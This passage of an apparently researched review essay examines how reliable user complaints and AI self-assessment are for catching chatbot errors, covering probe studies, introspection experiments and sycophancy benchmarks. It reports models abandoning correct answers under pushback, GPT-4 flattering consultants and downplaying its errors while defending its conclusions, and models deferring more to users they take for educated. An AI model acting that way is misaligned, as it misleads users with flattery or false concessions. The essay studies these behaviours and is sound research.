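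Some current systems may already be below that level, depending on how one counts errors. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) scored 12,681 claims that a chatbot made in conversations about 60 issues, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100. Only 4.3% of claims scored 50 or below, and about half of those scored exactly 50. But a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such claim. The error rate is therefore much higher per conversation than per claim, and a user who complains may not say which claim they mean.

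Complaints won't necessarily become less reliable as models improve, because h and f may also change. If the remaining errors are subtler, users will catch fewer of them and h will fall. If users trust the model more, they may also complain less about right answers, which would lower f. A complaint multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by the ratio h/f. This ratio is 15 in the table, but Huang's results for disagreements give only 1.2, or 1.9 using the second model's judgements. With those ratios and an error rate of 10%, a complaint would raise the chance that the answer is wrong to just 12% or 18%.

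The ratio also depends on the kind of error. A Pennsylvania resident who corrects an outdated answer about the governor is very likely to be right. Users who share a popular misconception, however, may object to the right answer and accept the wrong one. f could then be higher than h, and a complaint would be evidence that the answer was right. This limitation is serious because self-checks are also weak on misconceptions learned in training.

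Having few complaints is a different problem from having unreliable ones. Suppose only a tenth as many users complain, so h falls to 3% and f to 0.2%. With an error rate of 10%, a complaint is still right 62.5% of the time, if the people who still complain are as accurate as those who stopped. But the developer now hears about only 30 of the 1,000 errors. The chance that an answer without a complaint is wrong rises from 7.4% to 9.7%, so the lack of a complaint is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

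### Specific complaints, experts and visible sources

Defenders of complaints reply that these averages combine useful reports with ones that a developer could reasonably ignore. The best evidence for this concerns specific complaints. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who got no clarifying questions requested some change to 61% of faulty answers and 39% of correct ones. If 10% of answers are faulty, such a request raises the chance that an answer is faulty to only about 15%. A complaint that names a broken requirement raises it to at least 56%, given the 38% hit rate and a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%. Requirements are easier to check than facts, so specific complaints about facts may be less reliable. But unlike a thumbs-down, they at least give the developer a claim to look up.

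The evidence that experts do better is weaker, consisting mainly of interviewees' accounts of their own abilities and isolated cases such as the comics expert. People are most convincing when they correct something they know first-hand, as when a participant in the *SEAM* trial pointed out that an animal the system had recorded as a cat was a pet rat. The users who voted on the paper-review website were probably researchers, yet they still seem to have dismissed some correct points, which is a reason not to rely on expertise alone. A developer would also need to find out which users are experts on which subjects.

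Visible sources can help, but only if people use them. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing sources helped people reject wrong answers but also made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. In their own experiment, participants opened a source for 46% of the answers without clarifying questions and 37% of those with them. In the pilot, 21 people could have found the factual error by comparing the answer with its source, but only one person caught it.

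## Whether a model knows more about its own correctness than an observer does

Users and a second model can both check a model's answers from outside, but only the second model can check every answer. If the second model predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, self-assessment is mainly a judgement of how hard a question is or how plausible an answer looks, and a developer could use an outside checker instead. If the first model predicts its own errors better than any outsider can, its internal states contain privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that outsiders can't get.

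Optimists don't strictly need models to have privileged knowledge of their own correctness, because an estimate like P(IK) can be useful even if it reflects only the difficulty of the questions. But without privileged knowledge, there is no particular reason to have the model that gave an answer also judge it, and there is some reason to prefer an outside judge, which may not have learned the same falsehoods.

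### How the test works

Researchers have the target model answer several thousand questions and mark its answers right or wrong. They train one predictor on the target's own activations, and another on the activations that a different model produces for the same questions. Both predictors learn from the same marks. The result is the difference between them:

gap = AUROC(own activations) − AUROC(other model's activations)

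In another version, the researchers train the two models themselves to predict whether the target will be right.

A positive gap is evidence of privileged knowledge only if the two models are about equally capable. A stronger model may predict better simply because it has learned more of the right answers, so researchers usually swap the models' roles.

### Models that predict each other's correctness

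Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. Given the question and the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. When the models were given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

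Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their correctness. These two figures only weakly support this conclusion, because a predictor that always predicted "right" would have scored about 78% on Llama's answers. Two predictors with the same accuracy can also differ in how well they rank the questions. However, the researchers report similar results without training and with other models.

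Their evidence that an outside checker can work is stronger. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, and its AUROC averaged 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model's answers. It also did well on models whose answers were not in its training data. On Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, the checker reached 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own P(True). Another version of the checker received only the chosen option, and leaving out the name of the answering model lowered its AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

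These comparisons somewhat favour the checker, because it learned from eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor and Qwen3-32B had no training in judging its own answers. The results suggest that most of the skill of predicting errors carries over from one model to another, but they don't rule out privileged knowledge.

Checking a finished answer doesn't seem to require having written it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B reviewed wrong answers it had not written. It changed 75% of the answers designed to be hard to reject, 93% of the easier ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. How often it changed an answer depended on how plausible the answer was, which an outsider can also judge.

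### Questions on which two models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual comparison can hide privileged knowledge. They trained probes on activations from three models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), taken at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. They used three datasets that test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test maths (MATH and GSM1K).

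On the full sets, Llama's and Qwen's own activations predicted their correctness no better than another model's activations did. Gemma's own activations did better by about 0.02 on factual questions. But they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness, so Gemma may just represent questions better. Much of the probes' performance came from the subject of the question. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance.

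Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 55 and both wrong on 25, while only A is right on 10 and only B on 10. A probe on B's activations that predicts B's results perfectly, but has no separate information about A, would also predict A's results correctly on 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.78. The published figures imply that the real probes scored about 0.74 to 0.80 on factual questions. A's activations could therefore contain private information about A even if a probe on them predicted A's results no better than a probe on B's activations did.

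To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. A model's own activations then had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but still had none in maths.

The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

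(AUROC own − AUROC outside) / (1 − AUROC outside)

Averaged over layers, the gains in AUROC are small. When the researchers added Qwen3-32B as another possible outsider, the three smaller models' own probes beat the outside probe by 0.015 to 0.034 on the factual sets. The largest gain was for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the figures imply about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the outside one. Across the nine combinations, the implied scores for a model's own probe are between 0.50 and 0.57, barely better than chance. At the best single layer, the gain reached 0.081, though choosing the best layer may exaggerate it.

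Ashuach and colleagues argue that question difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because it should have hurt both probes equally. But selecting these questions does handicap the outside probe. In the example, the probe on B's activations would be wrong on every question where A and B differ, because A fails on those questions whenever B succeeds. The gap is good evidence that at least one of the two models has private information, but it overstates how much a developer would gain from reading the target's own activations. Finding these questions also requires an answer key, and the advantage mostly disappears over all questions.

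### Why recall might differ from reasoning

Whether a model has retained an obscure fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training text and on accidents of training. An outsider can estimate that a birthday is obscure, but not which of two similar models retained it. A model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers, gained one about a quarter to two fifths of the way through, and kept improving from there, as one would expect if the signal builds up while the model retrieves the fact. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, such as the number of steps, which any capable model can estimate from the question.

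The timing of the measurement may also explain the maths result. The probes used activations recorded before the model began its working, when it had not yet made any mistakes in the solution. The test suggests that, at that point, these models cannot predict their success at maths better than an observer can. Activations recorded during or after the working could still contain evidence, unavailable to an observer, that the model had made a mistake.

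*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a mechanism that could give a model information an observer lacks about whether it can recall facts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In two small Gemma 2 models, some features were active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names it couldn't. The same features made this distinction for basketball players, films, cities and songs. "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known names, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown names.

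When the researchers then strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all questions about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

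These features affect whether a model answers, but they indicate whether it recognises a name, not whether its answer is correct. Any model will recognise Pennsylvania, so the features would not show that its answer about the state's governor is out of date. An observer could also predict much of this signal, because most models recognise the same famous names. The signal should be hardest for an observer to predict for names that a particular model has barely learned, because two models are likely to differ on those. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts.

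A trace of recall probably doesn't help much with self-consistent errors. Ashuach and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), which found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves a right one. This can't hold in every case, since Tan and colleagues' probes did better than chance on self-consistent errors. But the probes improved when they also used a second model's activations, which suggests that those activations contained information the first model lacked.

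### What introspection experiments add

There is better evidence that models have private access to some of their internal states. Lindsey added a concept's activation pattern to a Claude model, a change that someone reading the conversation could not have detected. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement of whether it had meant to write the word therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

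*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an added pattern. By default, a group of features in the later layers promotes the answer "no". An added pattern activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "no" features so that the model can report the pattern. When the researchers returned the "no" features to their usual levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

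The ability to detect these patterns comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported a pattern in 42% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on sample answers alone. More training can strengthen the ability. A small trained addition to Gemma's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

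A model may also have more information than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added patterns to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had been added, even though its intermediate layers contained clear signs of the pattern. After it received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This supports the optimists' view that self-assessment can be poor because prompts fail to draw out what a model knows.

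These experiments created a disturbance in the model's activations and asked the model to notice it, so they did not test whether a model can recognise its own factual errors. A falsehood learned in training probably causes no such disturbance, since the model retrieves it in the same way as a true fact. Lindsey also found that detecting an inserted word was most sensitive to a different layer from two of the other abilities tested, and suggests that different kinds of introspection rely on different mechanisms. Detecting added patterns is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own answers.

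### Predicting one's own behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) found no sign of privileged access in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where the task was to predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one example of such a change, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when its two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

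The researchers collected thousands of such experiments on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, separately, on as many of the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training.

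Earlier results conflict. According to Karvonen and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. *Looking Inward* (2024) found no advantage on that kind of task with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but found one when models predicted their own choices in simple hypothetical situations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that models may first need to learn the general patterns in the target's behaviour, which may take more data, before private information can help.

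Their result is consistent with the advantage in factual recall, because a model could have a private signal of whether it has retrieved a name without having access to the reasons for its behaviour.

### What would settle the question

The most useful next step would be to repeat the disagreement test on frontier models, which nobody seems to have done. The largest model that Ashuach and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B, had an advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. The test would need more obscure questions for frontier models, because they rarely get well-documented facts wrong and so would seldom disagree about them. It also requires activations from two models, so a developer might have to use two of its own, trained on different text.

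A fair test for maths would record the model's activations both while it works through a problem and afterwards. For factual errors, researchers would need to separate guesses about obscure facts from falsehoods the model has learned. The model's own activations should predict correctness better when it is guessing, while an outside model trained on better or more recent text should do better at catching learned falsehoods.

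A developer choosing a checker also needs to know whether the model's own activations add anything to a good outside checker. Researchers could test this by training one checker with those activations and one without, then comparing them on all questions, not just those where two models differ. If both scored the same, the developer would lose nothing by relying on the outside checker, even if the model had some privileged knowledge.

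## Whether a model can tell a right complaint from a wrong one

When a user says an answer is wrong, the model has to weigh the complaint against its own confidence in the answer. Neither is fully reliable, so the model will abandon right answers if it always defers to users and keep errors they have caught if it never does.

### Measuring both kinds of change

A useful response to complaints changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Researchers therefore have to report both the share of wrong first answers a model corrects after a challenge and the share of right first answers it abandons. Either rate alone can make a bad policy look perfect. In its multi-turn part, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study with 1.2 million trials, keeps only conversations in which the first answer was right. This measures how often models abandon right answers, but a model that ignored every user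 would get the best possible score.

The effect of user challenges on accuracy also depends on how many of the challenged answers were wrong to begin with, as it does when a model reviews its answers unprompted. Suppose a model corrects 60% of the wrong answers that users challenge and abandons 20% of the right ones. It gains a net 20 right answers per 100 challenges if half of the challenged answers were wrong, but loses a net 12 if only a tenth were.

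### Combining confidence with a complaint

The formula for how likely a complaint is to be right, with hit rate h and false alarm rate f, also works for a single answer if 1 − c, where c is the model's confidence, takes the place of the overall error rate:

odds of being wrong after a complaint = (1 − c) / c × h / f

The table shows the resulting chance that the answer is wrong. The first column of results uses the illustrative ratio of 15, and the second uses the ratio of about 1.9 from the re-judged sample of real disagreements in Huang's study.

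| Confidence before the complaint | Complaints 15 times likelier after an error | Complaints 1.9 times likelier after an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 18% |
| 60% | 91% | 56% |

With reliable users, a model should therefore keep an answer it is 99% confident in and seriously doubt one it is 60% confident in. A complaint makes an answer more likely wrong than right if the model's confidence was below about 94% for the higher ratio, or about 66% for the lower one.

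These figures assume that the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model is right only 90% of the time when it states 99% confidence, the chance of an error after a complaint from the more reliable users is 62.5%, not 13%. An overconfident model would therefore dismiss complaints it should take seriously.

The calculation also assumes that users catch the model's confident errors as often as its hesitant ones. That assumption fails when users share the model's misconceptions. A model can't measure h and f from a single conversation, but a developer could estimate them from many checked complaints.

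A model can also have good reason to doubt its answer without having a better one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and B and C 20% each, and a reliable user says only that A is wrong. The chance that A is right falls to 9%, while B and C rise to about 45% each. The complaint is good evidence against A but doesn't help the model choose between B and C. For that, the user would have to name an answer or give a reason, or the model would have to work on the problem further.

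### What the early experiments counted

Early research on challenged answers found that models gave way too easily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants wrongly admitted mistakes when users pushed back. The FlipFlop experiment (Laban and colleagues, 2023) followed each model's answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Its ten models changed 46% of their answers on average across seven classification tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy often fell, though the 46% includes corrections as well as new mistakes.

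In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to maths and medical questions. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the challenge changed whether the answer was correct, which happened in 58.19% of cases. The model moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, which they call progressive sycophancy, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%, which they call regressive sycophancy.

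Three quarters of the "sycophancy" was therefore improvement. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, criticises using one label for both giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction.

Both percentages are shares of all the replies, so they also don't give the two rates. If half of the first answers had been wrong, the models would have corrected 87% of their errors and abandoned 29% of their right answers. If 80% had been wrong, the same totals would mean they corrected 54% of their errors and abandoned 73% of their right answers. The headline figure would be 58% in both cases, even though the first pattern would be useful and the second harmful.

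Gupta and colleagues found another problem with the wording of the challenges. Fanous and colleagues had reported that models gave way more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. An objection made in advance has to name an answer ("I think it's C"), but the two mildest objections made afterwards said only that the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added an objection that comes after the answer and also names an alternative.

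In tests on three small open models, the share of replies that matched the user's claim was 14 to 49 percentage points higher when the user named an answer. When the user named an answer in both cases, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, with models giving way less when the objection came first. Just moving the formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question made one model abandon right answers 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often.

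These models have 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be steadier. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust small differences between models in any test that uses a single wording. When a user names an answer, the model can check it or copy it, and the share of replies that match the user's claim doesn't distinguish the two.

### The same objection from a user and in a comparison

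A model that can pick the better of two answers may still judge badly when a user disputes its own answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this by giving eight models the same disagreement in several forms. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently and presented the second model's answer to the first as a user's rebuttal. In another condition, the first model saw the question and both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

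About half of the original answers were right. Whenever the original was wrong, the rebuttal came from a model that had answered correctly, so accepting it always fixed the error. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the model met the other answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own, no user | 56% | 31% |
| User gives the full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
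| User gives about half the reasoning | 52% | 34% |
| User disputes one specific step | 59% | 38% |
| User formally asks it to assess the bare answer | 32% | 16% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 65% | 43% |
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% |

In every row, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had a modest ability to tell a right complaint from a wrong one. The gap between the two rates was widest in the side-by-side comparison, at about 25 points, but even there the models chose the wrong answer over their own right one almost a third of the time.

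The blunt message in the last row and the formal request contain the same information, a letter with no argument, yet the blunt message was several times as persuasive. This may be partly because the formal request also included an instruction to consider the earlier analysis, while "The answer should be C" can be read as an order to answer C. A user could write it whether they wanted a true answer or compliance.

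Adding the full reasoning to a formal rebuttal doubled the share of wrong answers that the models corrected, from 32% to 66%, but also nearly tripled the share of right answers that they abandoned, from 16% to 45%. The quality of the argument made some difference. A separate model scored the rebuttal and the original reasoning on a 25-point scale for 319 disagreements. Successful rebuttals scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, and failed ones scored 2.6 points lower. Because the scores varied widely (standard deviations of about 7), many weak arguments must have succeeded. Kim and Khashabi also read the conversations and found that the models seldom apologised, but changed or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer.

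Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o mini, were less likely to adopt the other answer in this comparison than after a user's full rebuttal. But only two became much better at judging which answer was right. The gap between corrected and abandoned answers widened by 15 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 13 for Llama 4 Scout, and changed by less than 4 points in either direction for the other six. Those two models, which had accepted nearly everything users told them, account for almost all of the average benefit.

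How readily a model should give way to complaints depends on how often they are right. Suppose the rates in the table held for real complaints. If 62.5% of the challenged answers were wrong, as the illustrative complaint rates and a 10% error rate imply, a model that responded as in the last row would gain about 30 right answers per 100 complaints, compared with 23 for the side-by-side comparison. If only 18% were wrong, as Huang's re-judged rates imply, the same model would lose about 45 right answers, compared with 15 for the side-by-side comparison. The most compliant behaviour therefore goes from the best of these to the worst as users become less reliable.

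### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

A bare challenge is a harder test because the model has to find the right answer itself. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", using separate conversations for the two replies. They graded the second answers by hand, which avoids some of the formatting problems that affect studies of self-correction.

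| Model | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after "You are wrong!" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 (23%) | 2 of 169 (1%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 14 of 169 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 (9%) | 72 of 133 (54%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | 30 of 133 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 (14%) | 9 of 131 (7%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 93 of 131 (71%) |
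| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 (9%) | 6 of 73 (8%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | 14 of 73 (19%) |

Only Gemini 3 Pro clearly met the standard under both challenges. Its score still fell by three answers after "You are wrong!" because it had more than five times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little after "Are you sure?" but abandoned 71% of its right answers when the user flatly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 lost far more after the mild question than after the contradiction. The models had probably learned different habits for the two phrases. A difference in evidence is unlikely to explain the pattern, since a flat contradiction is at least as strong a sign of error as a question.

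The two rates aren't quite symmetrical, because any change to a right answer counts as abandoning it, while a wrong answer counts as corrected only if the model then solves the problem. Claude may have changed as many of its wrong answers as its right ones but reached other wrong answers, so its low correction rate doesn't show that it defended its errors.

The researchers also challenged every answer, right or wrong, so a challenge gave the model no information about whether its answer was correct. A model that assumed the complaints came from reliable users would have had good reason to doubt its answers, especially on questions where it was wrong a third of the time. But a model that doubts its answer to a maths problem should work through the problem again, and doing so should lead it back to most of its right answers. The model lost 93 of its 131 right answers, which is too many if it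 really checked them.

In a third set of conversations, Saadat and Nemzer asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to a model's score if its first answer was right and subtracted it if it was wrong. Gemini scored highest, at 13,795, which the researchers connect to its steadiness under challenge. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would score 13,800 by rating its confidence 100 every time, so the score is not evidence that Gemini was more confident when it was right.

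Claude scored 7,876 points and GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, compared with the 6,200 and 6,600 they would have scored by always reporting a confidence of 100. No constant confidence could have produced scores that high, so both models must have tended to report lower confidence when they were wrong. This signal could have helped them decide which challenges to accept, but they still abandoned many right answers.

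All four models have newer successors, and each result comes from a single run with two fixed phrases. The figures are more useful for showing how much current-style assistants can differ in behavior than for ranking today's products.

### When right answers give way more easily

On medical questions, models can do worse than treat right and wrong complaints alike. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, questioned ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and pushed back up to four times. The objections began with mild confusion, then moved to a restated misconception, a personal counterexample and open scepticism about the AI. Another model, o4-mini, wrote the objections and judged whether the answer had changed.

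Each PubMedQA question asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. After four rounds, GPT-5 had changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 had changed 97.5% of its right answers. The Gemini models changed fewer of their answers, but they too kept wrong ones somewhat more often than right ones. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only exception to this pattern, though it changed most of its right and wrong answers, but a figure caption in the same paper describes the pattern as present in every model.

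Kim and colleagues summarise the asymmetry by dividing the share of wrong answers a model kept by the share of right answers it kept. A high ratio can make the difference look larger than it is. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio among the OpenAI models, 5.1, but it kept only about 13% of its wrong answers and 2.5% of its right ones. GPT-5's ratio was only 2.7, but the gap between its two shares was wider in percentage points.

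This contradicts Kim and Khashabi's finding that models change wrong answers more readily than right ones. The objections probably explain the difference. In the multiple-choice experiment, the objection to a wrong answer always contained the right one, often with sound reasoning, so a model could do better than chance just by assessing the argument. In the medical experiment, o4-mini's task was to object to every answer, so there was no particular reason to expect better objections to wrong answers than to right ones. A model that changed a wrong answer could also switch to the other wrong option.

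That would explain equal rates, but not why the models changed right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. If "maybe" was often wrong, and is harder to argue against than a plain yes or no, the models would keep more of their wrong answers for a reason unrelated to confidence. This possibility needs testing before anyone concludes that models are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

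The other set of questions asked for diagnoses in real case reports, and the models varied widely in how well they resisted objections. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave its original diagnosis in 94.2% of cases after four objections. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 4.7%, and both Claude models changed more than half of their diagnoses after the first, mildest objection. The researchers had left extended thinking off for the Claude models and limited their replies to 300 tokens, which may have hurt their performance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as the judge for 500 of the cases, every model appeared to change its answer less often.

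Kim and colleagues treat high resistance as the better result. But for these diagnoses they don't separate right first answers from wrong ones, so 94.2% could reflect sound judgement or a tendency to disregard complaints. They also found that models opened with the same compliments, such as "You're absolutely right to question this", whether they kept their answer or dropped it, so a user can't tell from the opening whether the model has reconsidered.

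### Defending an error

Models can also keep their first answers too often, and the same model can show both faults. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice. The prompt attributed the advice to another model and stated that model's accuracy. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

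Gemma changed its choice in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, it never changed its choice if the advice agreed with that answer or was blank. The question was the same in both cases, so seeing its own answer was enough to make the model more likely to keep it. This fits with models being more confident in answers presented as their own.

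Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with the ideal response under Bayes' rule. For example, if a model gives 80% to one of two options and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other, its confidence in the first option should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

It should become less sure but keep its answer. The models gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with advice that agreed with them. They tended to keep an answer because it was their own, but they also overreacted to contradiction. Which tendency is stronger may depend on details such as how strongly the user objects and whether the first answer is still in view. An adviser with a stated accuracy is a much clearer source than an ordinary user, so the effects may be larger or smaller with user complaints.

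Researchers have also found stubbornness in ordinary office work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick analysed 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions.

When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 typically added statistics and further support for its first conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. As they continued to question it, it used a wider range of tactics, such as showing detailed calculations and referring to what "we" had found. It sometimes admitted errors but presented them as minor.

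This is the opposite of the FlipFlop result, and the type of question may explain much of the difference. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong and easy to swap, whereas an investment recommendation rests on argument, and asking the model to justify it invites more. Walsh's account doesn't give separate rates for sound and unsound recommendations, so the study shows that GPT-4 defended its conclusions, but not whether it defended bad ones more than good ones. GPT-4 is also an old model. The finding still matters for users because a consultant who checks an answer only by questioning the model may end up with more reasons to believe it but no new evidence.

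Models resist a claim more easily when it is plainly false. In *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models* (2026), Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, to seven older models. According to the Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. The share of false statements affirmed ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5, and the models were more likely to accept obscure claims than familiar ones. This difference roughly fits the calculation for a single answer, since a model should be much harder to persuade about the sides of a square than about a fact it has barely learned. Repetition itself should count for very little, because a user who says the same thing 50 times has supplied one piece of evidence.

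### Who the user appears to be

A complaint from an expert is usually better evidence than one from a novice, so a model has some reason to consider who is objecting. An informal experiment suggests that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, did this crudely. In each of 1,000 conversations, the model solved a school maths problem correctly and the user then insisted on a wrong answer. The experimenter altered the model's activations along directions that earlier research had linked to its guesses about a user's education.

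With its activations unaltered, Llama adopted the wrong answer 62% of the time. This rose to 97% when the experimenter shifted the activations towards an educated user, and fell to 39% when the experimenter shifted them towards an uneducated one. A random alteration made no difference. In a follow-up where the model was wrong and the user right, Llama almost always accepted corrections from users it classed as educated and was more resistant to those from users it classed as uneducated.

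Perceived education therefore changed both rates in the same direction, making the model more or less compliant but no better at telling right complaints from wrong ones. For a question about drug doses, giving an apparent pharmacist more credit could improve the average result. For school arithmetic, it is hard to justify, because the model can check the sum and the answer doesn't depend on the user's education. The shifted model also wrote shorter replies to users it took to be educated, which suggests that it agreed without checking. Current models may respond differently, but the test is worth repeating on them because users who write less formally may have a harder time getting real errors fixed.

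### Working through a complaint

The experiments suggest an order for handling a complaint: recheck the answer, find out what the objection rests on, and only then decide.

Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2022 is asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It answers Tom Wolf, and the user replies, "That's wrong." If the model silently repeated the question, it would probably produce Wolf again. A better recheck would be to look for reasons the answer might be wrong. The question concerns a date after the training text ends. Wolf was also in his second term, and Pennsylvania doesn't allow a governor a third in a row, so he had to leave office in January 2023. A model that combines these facts should drop the answer before giving the complaint any weight.

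The recheck doesn't give the model a new answer, however. If the model has a search tool, it can look up the current governor. Otherwise, it should say that its answer is probably out of date and ask whom the user has in mind and how they know. If the user says that Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023, this fits the end of Wolf's term, so the model should revise its answer and say that the new name came from the user.

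Suppose a user asks how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model answers one, and the user says there are two. The model can spell out D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K and count again. If this raises its confidence to 99.9%, the chance that its answer is wrong is only about 1.5%, even after a complaint from a reliable user. The model should keep its answer and ask where the user sees the second D. It should also show the letters, so that the user can find the mistake, whoever made it.

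Asking the user for a reason helps only if the model then tests that reason. The models Kim and Khashabi tested accepted more false answers as well as more true ones when the user supplied an argument. Where possible, the model or the company running it can put the two answers side by side without indicating which came from the user. This takes an extra pass, and the evidence so far suggests that it helps most with models that give in too easily.

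A falsehood learned in training is the hardest case. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F and a user says 350°F, rechecking will tend to confirm 450°F. The user's source then matters more than the model's confidence. A recipe that the user can quote, or several found by a search, is evidence from outside the model. If neither is available, the model should give both temperatures, say that it can't tell which is right, and suggest checking a cookbook.

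## What many complaints together show, and what training on them does

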